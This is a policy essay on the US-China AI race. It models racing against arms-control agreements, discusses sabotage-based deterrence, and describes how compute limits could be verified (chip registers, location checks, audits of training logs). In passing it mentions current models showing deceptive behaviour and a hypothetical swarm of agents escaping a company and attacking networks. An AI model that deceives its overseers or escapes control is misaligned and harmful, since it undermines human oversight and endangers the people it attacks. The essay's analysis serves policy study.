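| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
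|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Here, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

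When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

That result both supports and undermines the entente strategy. A larger lead makes the leader safer, and democracies that pooled their projects would reduce the number of teams. But a coalition that planned to use its AI to defeat the loser of the race would raise enmity. If it doubled enmity, it would have to double its lead to stay as safe as before.

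The percentages mean little. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, can improve it only by slowing down, and can't make agreements. The last assumption matters for the finding about knowledge because an agreement would require each side to learn more about the other's progress, but could also commit both to precautions they would otherwise drop.

### When racing is worth the risk

Suppose an American president has to choose between racing and an agreement with China to limit AI. Let a catastrophe be worth 0, winning the race 100, losing it 20 and a kept agreement 60. The president expects a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe even under the agreement. If racing has a catastrophe risk of r, the two choices are worth

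- racing: (1 − r) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) = 76 × (1 − r);
- agreement: 0.95 × 60 = 57.

Racing is better only if r is below 25 per cent, since 76 × 0.75 = 57. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Racing is better if its catastrophe risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The chance of winning is 90% | 38% |
| The chance of winning is 50% | 5% |
| Winning is worth only 60, because the winner abuses its power at home | Never better |
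| Losing is worth 0 | 19% |
| The agreement has a 15% catastrophe risk | 33% |
| There is a 30% chance that China breaks the agreement and wins | 40% |
| A catastrophe is worth −1,000 | 6% |

Advocates of the entente often stress how terrible it would be to lose to an autocracy. That alone makes racing less attractive, because anyone who races may lose. It strengthens the case for racing only if an agreement with China might fail. If there is a 30 per cent chance that China cheats and wins, lowering the value of losing from 20 to 0 raises the threshold for preferring an agreement from 40 to 43 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether China would keep a deal and whether anyone could catch it cheating.

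Each side's confidence of winning matters just as much. If China valued the outcomes the same way and had the remaining 30 per cent chance of winning, a race would be worth at most 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 to it, and it would prefer the agreement even if racing were perfectly safe. The danger is that both governments expect to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side could honestly believe it was ahead.

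Nobody knows the value of r. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 per cent for racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, though he was not speaking only of a race with China. If the risk is 15 per cent, racing is the better choice under the first set of assumptions, but an agreement is better under several of the others.

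The 25 per cent threshold is more than 80,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first nuclear test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations suggested the real risk was lower.

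### Whether each side would stop if the other did

The president's choice also depends on what China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did.

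In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one ninth. Very little trust is needed, but only because winning alone is worth so little in the example. Katzke and Futerman defend this by arguing that the winner would face war, loss of control, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Someone who thought a democracy could win safely would put the value of winning well above 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

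Roussel and colleagues allow for both possibilities. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and the result depends mainly on how harmful they think losing control would be compared with the benefits of winning. If they fear losing control enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, they may both want a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

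They also find that a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Under the entente strategy, sharing AI's benefits would therefore make a pause easier by reducing what the loser stands to lose, while military superiority would make it harder. Although two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, the group thinks the conditions for a pause are still limited, though improving.

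### How much safety a lead can buy

The strongest reply to Tegmark is that a country far enough ahead can stop and fix problems without being overtaken, which it could not do if its rival were level with it. Anthropic and other supporters of chip controls therefore regard a large lead as a safety measure.

In September 2026 Amodei said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not study those dangers in them. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

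According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead.

Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead and runs at half speed while China does not slow down. Each month the United States makes half a month's progress and China makes a full month's, so the lead shrinks by half a month. It is gone after

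12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months.

In that time the United States has made 12 months' progress, so it has gained 12 extra months for safety work. With a lead of seven months, about the average Epoch AI measured, it would gain only seven. That is less than the year or two Amodei wants, and it leaves no margin for overestimating the lead.

At the end of the 24 months, China has caught up. A coalition can use each month of its lead for safety or keep it for military superiority, but not both. If Amodei's rule were followed to its limit, the democracies would reach powerful AI at the same time as China, without the military superiority that serves as the "stick" in the entente strategy.

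The calculation could be too pessimistic because it assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. Chinese labs learn from American models, partly through distillation, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If half of China's progress came from American models and slowed with them, China would progress at three quarters of its usual speed. The lead would then shrink by a quarter of a month each month and last 48 months instead of 24.

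Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is even more optimistic, estimating that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed does not rise in proportion to compute, so the American lab might work only 1.9 times as fast. If it slowed to half speed, it would still work at 95 per cent of the Chinese lab's pace, so a 12-month lead would last 20 years.

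If American labs had been working nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily, but Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier since 2023. Copying may explain why the lead hasn't grown, in which case the United States would need to stop the copying before relying on its compute. Parrack accepts that the lead is largely an illusion if China can steal models or research secrets, and wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve security.

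Parrack also suggests that pacing might slow development only a little overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The safety laws that American states have debated would require much less than slowing to half speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that the main bills in California and New York require large companies to disclose, among other things, how they want their models to behave. A company can write such a document without losing months in the race with China.

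### A closing window

A lead provides time for safety work only if the rival lets the leading side use that time. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China's leaders think they had to act soon or permanently lose the chance.

Japan faced such a window in 1941. That summer the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to restrain it. Japanese leaders knew their navy would run out of fuel within about two years, so in December they attacked Pearl Harbor while they could still fight.

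Fear of a rising rival does not always lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries came to tolerate each other's weapons.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a crisis over AI because of TSMC's factories. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. Export controls have reduced one of the losses China would face from a blockade, since they already bar it from buying most of the chips that would be cut off. The United States would lose its main source of chips.

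But a blockade would not remove the chips already in American data centres, so the United States would keep its advantage in compute for some time. China would also risk a war with a nuclear power and the loss of much of its foreign trade. Its leaders might accept those risks if they thought China would otherwise be disarmed by American AI, but they would be unlikely to accept them just to prevent a rival from having somewhat better models.

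Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American research, the race won't produce a lasting lead, and if it can't, China has a reason to attack before the United States builds superintelligence. They rely on the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and they quote Amodei's hopes for "robust military superiority" as a reason for China to feel threatened.

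The usual reply is that no such advantage will arrive suddenly. Jeffrey Ding expects AI to change armed forces as slowly as electricity did. He adds in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that electricity mattered mostly in communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, China has no reason to strike first. But the United States then has little reason to race either, since winning would not bring the dominance that is supposed to justify the risk. Still, Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken belief that a first strike is coming could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

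### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, think threats of attack could prevent a race for dominance. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain complete dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

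They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spy on the project to learn what it is building.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack data centres or their power plants openly with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a defender couldn't stop every attack on its data centres. Missiles can destroy any data centre above ground, and one below ground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. To keep deterrence stable, they advise states to tell each other which actions would provoke which response, avoid fortifying data centres, and build them far from cities. They also advise states to accept inspections, so that a rival doesn't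 attack a data centre that only runs chatbots.

"Superintelligence Strategy" wants the United States to keep its advantage, and supports chip controls, domestic chip factories and AI weapons. It opposes a bid for a monopoly on power, such as the Manhattan Project for AGI that a commission advising Congress recommended in 2024. The entente strategy falls somewhere between the policies the paper supports and the bid it opposes. Amodei doesn't propose a single government project, but he does want rivals to end up facing "a superior foe", and a Chinese official might not see much difference between that and a bid for monopoly.

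Sabotage has probably become easier since they wrote, judging by AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The difficulty lies more in what happens afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that deterrence could discourage a race, but make three objections:

- An act of sabotage could escalate into war.
- Sabotage would probably slow AI down without stopping it. If each operation cost a project three months, the attacker would need a new success every three months just to hold it still.
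- If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only missiles would be left, and every crisis would be more dangerous.

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a cautionary example for the second objection. Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret weapons programme, and inspectors did not learn its full extent until after the 1991 Gulf War.

An attack on a rival's AI project is also hard to time, because a training run for a dangerous model looks much like any other, whereas a government can see a nuclear strike coming and knows what it means. An attacker that waits for proof may be too late, because the owner can copy the finished model to many places, but attacking early may start a conflict over an ordinary product. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the time between the first convincing evidence and the finished model could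 be very short.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a forecast of how rivals would respond to a bid for dominance than as a way to keep the peace.

### Whether China is racing for powerful AI

Tegmark predicted that the entente would make China race, and Amodei's rule assumes that China won't slow down. The evidence from 2026 does not clearly support either claim.

Some Chinese companies do want to build the most powerful AI they can. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that AGI is the goal. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the plan to argue that the United States should not pause. But the investment is spread over three years, and Nvidia's data-centre business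 brings in about twice that total in revenue in a single quarter.

The Chinese government appears to care more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI. Its August 2025 AI+ plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The government has no comparable public target for reaching AGI. It also restricts purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and lets companies release the weights of some of their best models. A government that expected the first powerful AI to decide who ruled the world would probably do neither. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

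None of this rules out a secret project. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what is being trained in it. China may also be restricting the H200 as part of a longer race, accepting weaker models now to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off. The People's Liberation Army is buying AI for drone swarms and cyberattacks, though this doesn't show that it wants superintelligence.

China may also have chosen to follow closely behind. The United States pays for the expensive experiments and takes the first risks, and Chinese labs copy what works for much less money. If so, an American slowdown would give China a reason to slow down too, at least until its labs ran out of things to copy. They would then have to decide whether to pay to take the lead themselves.

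The Chinese government's response to Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to seek both restraint and superiority. Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments on slowing AI, but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days. A year earlier, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* had argued that American pressure on Chinese AI was undermining any global framework for AI safety. Yet in the same month as Amodei's essay, the American and Chinese governments moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so the chip controls had not ended all cooperation.

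So far, Tegmark's prediction that China would race looks too strong. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and its leaders often talk about winning the AI race, but China has not visibly started a national project to build AGI first. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage. Until then, the claim that someone will soon build powerful AI whatever the democracies do rests mainly on what American companies are doing.

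## Arms control with rivals and how to verify it

The choice between racing and an agreement depends largely on whether China would keep its side, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. Both depend on what the agreement limits. Leaders give up almost nothing by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but no inspector could confirm that they had kept the promise. A cap on the largest training runs would require the leading side to give up far more, but it would be easier to check because training on that scale takes huge numbers of chips and as much electricity as a small city.

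### What an agreement could limit

Governments could forbid particular uses of AI. A coalition with superior AI would lose almost nothing by promising never to let software launch nuclear weapons, and the promise would reduce the risk of a war caused by a faulty program. The coalition would give up more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomous drones don't need a radio link that an enemy could cut, so they are an obvious way to turn better software into military strength. But China makes most of the world's small drones, and the coalition's smaller members might be safer if neither side could field millions of them without pilots. A promise not to attack power grids or hospitals would take away a means of sabotage that the United States has reportedly prepared in Russia. The coalition would probably still gain, because its own hospitals and water companies rely heavily on software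 that nobody can update.

A ceiling on training would stop both sides from building models above a certain size. The leader would reach the ceiling first and the follower would then catch up, so a coalition with a 12-month lead would lose that lead in about a year. In return, the coalition would get time for safety work and some assurance that its rival wasn't building anything stronger. The ceiling would also have to keep falling as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two thirds a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a limit of 10^26 calculations would have to drop to about 10^25 within two years to rule out the same models.

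A limit on speed would let both sides keep improving, but more slowly. If the limit were the same for both, it would favour the leader. Suppose again that the United States has 11 times as much compute as China. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, China can match an American model after about 19 months. If both governments let it only double each year, the delay becomes

ln 11 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 3.5 years.

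The coalition would give up fast progress and more than double its lead in months. For China to draw level, the agreement would have to let it grow faster. If American compute doubled each year while China's kept growing 4.5-fold, the two would meet after

ln 11 ÷ (ln 4.5 − ln 2) ≈ 3 years.

Negotiators could settle on something in between, but they would be deciding how long the United States stayed ahead, as well as how fast AI advanced.

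An agreement could also limit repression at home. The coalition would have to give up only what Amodei's rule already forbids, though for the United States that includes profiling citizens from purchased data. It would gain protection for the people whose treatment helped to justify the entente. But a ruling party is unlikely to give up methods it thinks it needs to survive, and foreigners could hardly check whether it had. In the earlier example, a state reads 840 billion tokens of messages a day. A small model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion calculations per token, or 1.3 × 10^22 a day in total. An H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 3.4 × 10^19 a day, so the job takes about 400 chips, which would fit in one large room.

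Promises about human rights can have some effect even when governments break them. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted a passage on human rights, partly because the same document confirmed Europe's post-war borders. The Soviet Union did not honour the passage, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague spent years using it to publicise their governments' violations.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

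A country can check some things alone, for example with spy satellites, but needs its rival's cooperation for others, such as those that require inspectors. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer by josefely (2026) on the forum LessWrong, uses this distinction.

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because few factories make them and each chip can carry a serial number. Each country would declare how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and inspectors would visit and check a random sample. If a country had secretly moved 1 per cent of its declared chips, a check of 300 would find at least one missing with a probability of

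1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

A sample of 300 is enough whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. Finding undeclared chips, such as smuggled ones, is much harder. For chips made in China, inspectors would need to see SMIC's production records, and probably its factories.

A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer sends it a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Hainan in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can only add to the delay. He could try to extract the key or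 take the chip offline, but under an agreement a chip's failure to answer would itself be grounds for a visit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose founder Dan Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has called for mandatory location verification on advanced chips.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand chips draw 150 to 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 150,000 American homes, and the cooling equipment is visible from space. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 2 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. In a year, a country running 1,000 H200s at 40 per cent of their top speed could do about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which was released in 2023. With today's better methods, the resulting model would be well ahead of GPT-4, but it would probably not be a frontier model unless the country linked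 many such sites.

### Checking what a training run did

Traffic between the chips in a data centre can help inspectors tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, which satellite images do not show. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a chip that serves customers mostly exchanges data with a few others. Inspectors could attach sealed devices to the cables to measure how much data passes through them without recording its contents.

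To find out what a training run did, inspectors would need the developer's records. Yonadav Shavit described a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips regularly save a hash of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if even one parameter does. The developer keeps a full log of the data, the program and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose stretches of the log at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the 1,000 stretches in a log, repeating 60 would expose the fraud about 95 per cent of the time and take 6 per cent of the original computation. But chips can round numbers in slightly different ways, so even a rerun of an honest log may not match exactly, and inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

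A rival would also learn how to build the model from the log. To prevent this, the two sides could run the checks in a sealed building, on computers that both had examined, and release only a yes-or-no result. Each side would then have to make sure the other hadn't hidden anything in the hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is one of the most detailed technical studies. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. With this many layers, none has to be very reliable. If each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5^6). Baker and colleagues think states could eventually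 verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, but many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

People in the industry agree that the tools aren't ready. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national institutes such as Britain's AISI jointly build the technical capacity.

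### Inspectors and whistleblowers

A resident inspector can learn things that no device measures, such as whether engineers avoid a certain corridor or whether the best researchers have all moved to a project nobody will discuss. But the same access would let a Chinese inspector at an American laboratory learn the methods that the entente strategy tries to keep from China.

Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding a secret site. If 1,000 people work on a hidden project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 100 people are needed, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Even 63 per cent may be too high. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees.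 Western governments learned its scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and spot checks | Declared chips that have gone missing | The size and place of every data centre | Familiar methods, but the two countries have no shared register |
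| Location checks | Chips moved abroad | Where the chips are | Nvidia plans a commercial version |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little that the rival can't already see | In use |
| Devices on cables | Whether chips are training a large model | When training happens, and how much | Research |
| Repeating parts of a run | False records of training | Data and methods, unless the site is sealed | Research |
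| Resident inspectors | Broken rules, suspicious behaviour | Almost everything | Starting inside American companies, but not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects | Whatever the person knows | In use, but unreliable |

### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Limits on cyber weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which are large, built in factories, and gone once destroyed. A cyber weapon may be little more than knowledge of a flaw in somebody's software. A government can't show that knowledge to an inspector without losing its advantage, because the inspector's country would repair the flaw or use it. The government also can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

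Trained models are easy to copy, and no government can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Since the same model can repair software or attack it, it would be unclear which models a ban on "cyber models" covered. Chips, like missiles, are physical objects that inspectors can count, so most verification schemes begin with them.

The alternative is to limit how countries use software, and judge their compliance by the attacks they carry out. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Five months later, Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine. The two countries were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so Russia's defenders could argue that the rule didn't apply. The rule also doesn't cover Volt Typhoon's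 intrusions into American networks, since the group gained access but apparently did no damage.

Unverified promises can sometimes be useful. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security firms saw less of this theft from China for a while, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the promise.

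### Whether a lead brings a rival to the table

Supporters of superiority argue that a rival makes concessions only when it is losing, while critics argue that a losing rival will see any agreement as surrender. Each side has an example from the Cold War.

The United States had its greatest nuclear advantage in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would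 have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Afterwards the Americans would still have known how to make more. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused any offer, so the episode doesn't prove that better terms would have worked. It is stronger evidence that even a complete monopoly may not produce an agreement.

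The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence for negotiating from strength. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles there unless talks made them unnecessary. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. That month, some Soviet officials reportedly feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Talks resumed in 1985. Under the treaty, both countries eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

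Verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was unusually intrusive. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. A missile that the treaty allowed had a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20, so the Americans used an X-ray scanner to tell them apart. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty.

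Pressure seems to have helped in the 1980s, though Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending and improve relations may have mattered more. The terms also differed from Baruch's. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up deployed weapons at the same time, and the Soviet Union kept enough other missiles to deter an attack. An AI agreement could follow that pattern if the coalition accepted limits and inspectors of its own. It would look more like the Baruch Plan if China had to stop while it was behind, in return for a share of benefits that the coalition could withdraw.

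In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress. This threat works only if China believes the United States would lift the restrictions once China complied. Entente supporters who want to keep export controls whatever China does are therefore giving up their best bargaining tool.

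### How chip controls affect a deal

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for inspections. It is uncertain how much inspection China would accept in return, since it has bought few of the H200s it can already get. An offer to sell newer chips, or the machines to make them, would be worth more to China but would require the coalition to give up more.

Export controls can also help with verification. A company that needs a licence to buy chips has to say who will use them, and the seller could require location checks on the chips. But controls encourage China to make its own chips, which foreigners can't easily count. A coalition that wants a complete register of chips may therefore prefer China to buy American ones.

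China might refuse chips that report to a foreign government. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American politicians had proposed tracking features for advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. An agreement would probably need location checks that China and the United States designed together and applied to both countries' chips.

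The controls are also a grievance for China. The Cairo Review traces them partly to the idea of "compute governance", which means controlling AI through the chips it runs on. Most proposals for verification rest on the same idea, so Chinese officials may suspect that a register of chips would be used to plan the next round of restrictions. Negotiations have continued anyway. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the day the rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect.

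### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
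2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

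The first step would make the other two easier to check, because a promise to train more slowly means little if nobody outside the company can see the training. But Chinese officials might not accept evaluators who satisfy the US government. They would want inspectors they trusted, and would have to admit similar ones to Chinese laboratories.

The third step conflicts with another part of the essay. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thinks AI matters most geopolitically. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that pacing was meant to begin after China had lost.

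In his November essay, Amodei again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His new proposals were mostly domestic. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of frontier development. Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

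Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's pause does little when its competitors keep going, which is also why Amodei wants the second and third steps.

### Reactions to the plan

Chinese commentators attacked the plan for combining cooperation with restriction. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance saw a commercial motive, since cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and chose whom to quote, but the contradiction Xiang describes is real. It need not make the plan fail. NATO could have been accused of the same contradiction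 in 1983, when it deployed missiles while negotiating to remove them, although it had said from the beginning what would make it stop deploying them.

In the United States, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Laws or government supervision would answer much of Karpf's objection, and Amodei's November proposals move in that direction.

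### Talks between the United States and China

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement is not binding, includes no inspections, and does not rule out using AI to advise a president or analyse the warnings he acts on.

The two governments had held one meeting on AI in Geneva that May. Under Trump, the subject moved into trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first AI dialogue within the countries' trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to People's Daily Online's *China and the United States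 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published wordings, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue".

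The next exchange was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent plans for the two sides to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. A warning could help if a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, because Chinese officials might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

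After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American companies still had to keep their lead. If his account is exact, the understanding goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But a small drone that picks its own target might not count as a major action, and the report describes no way to verify compliance.

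On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

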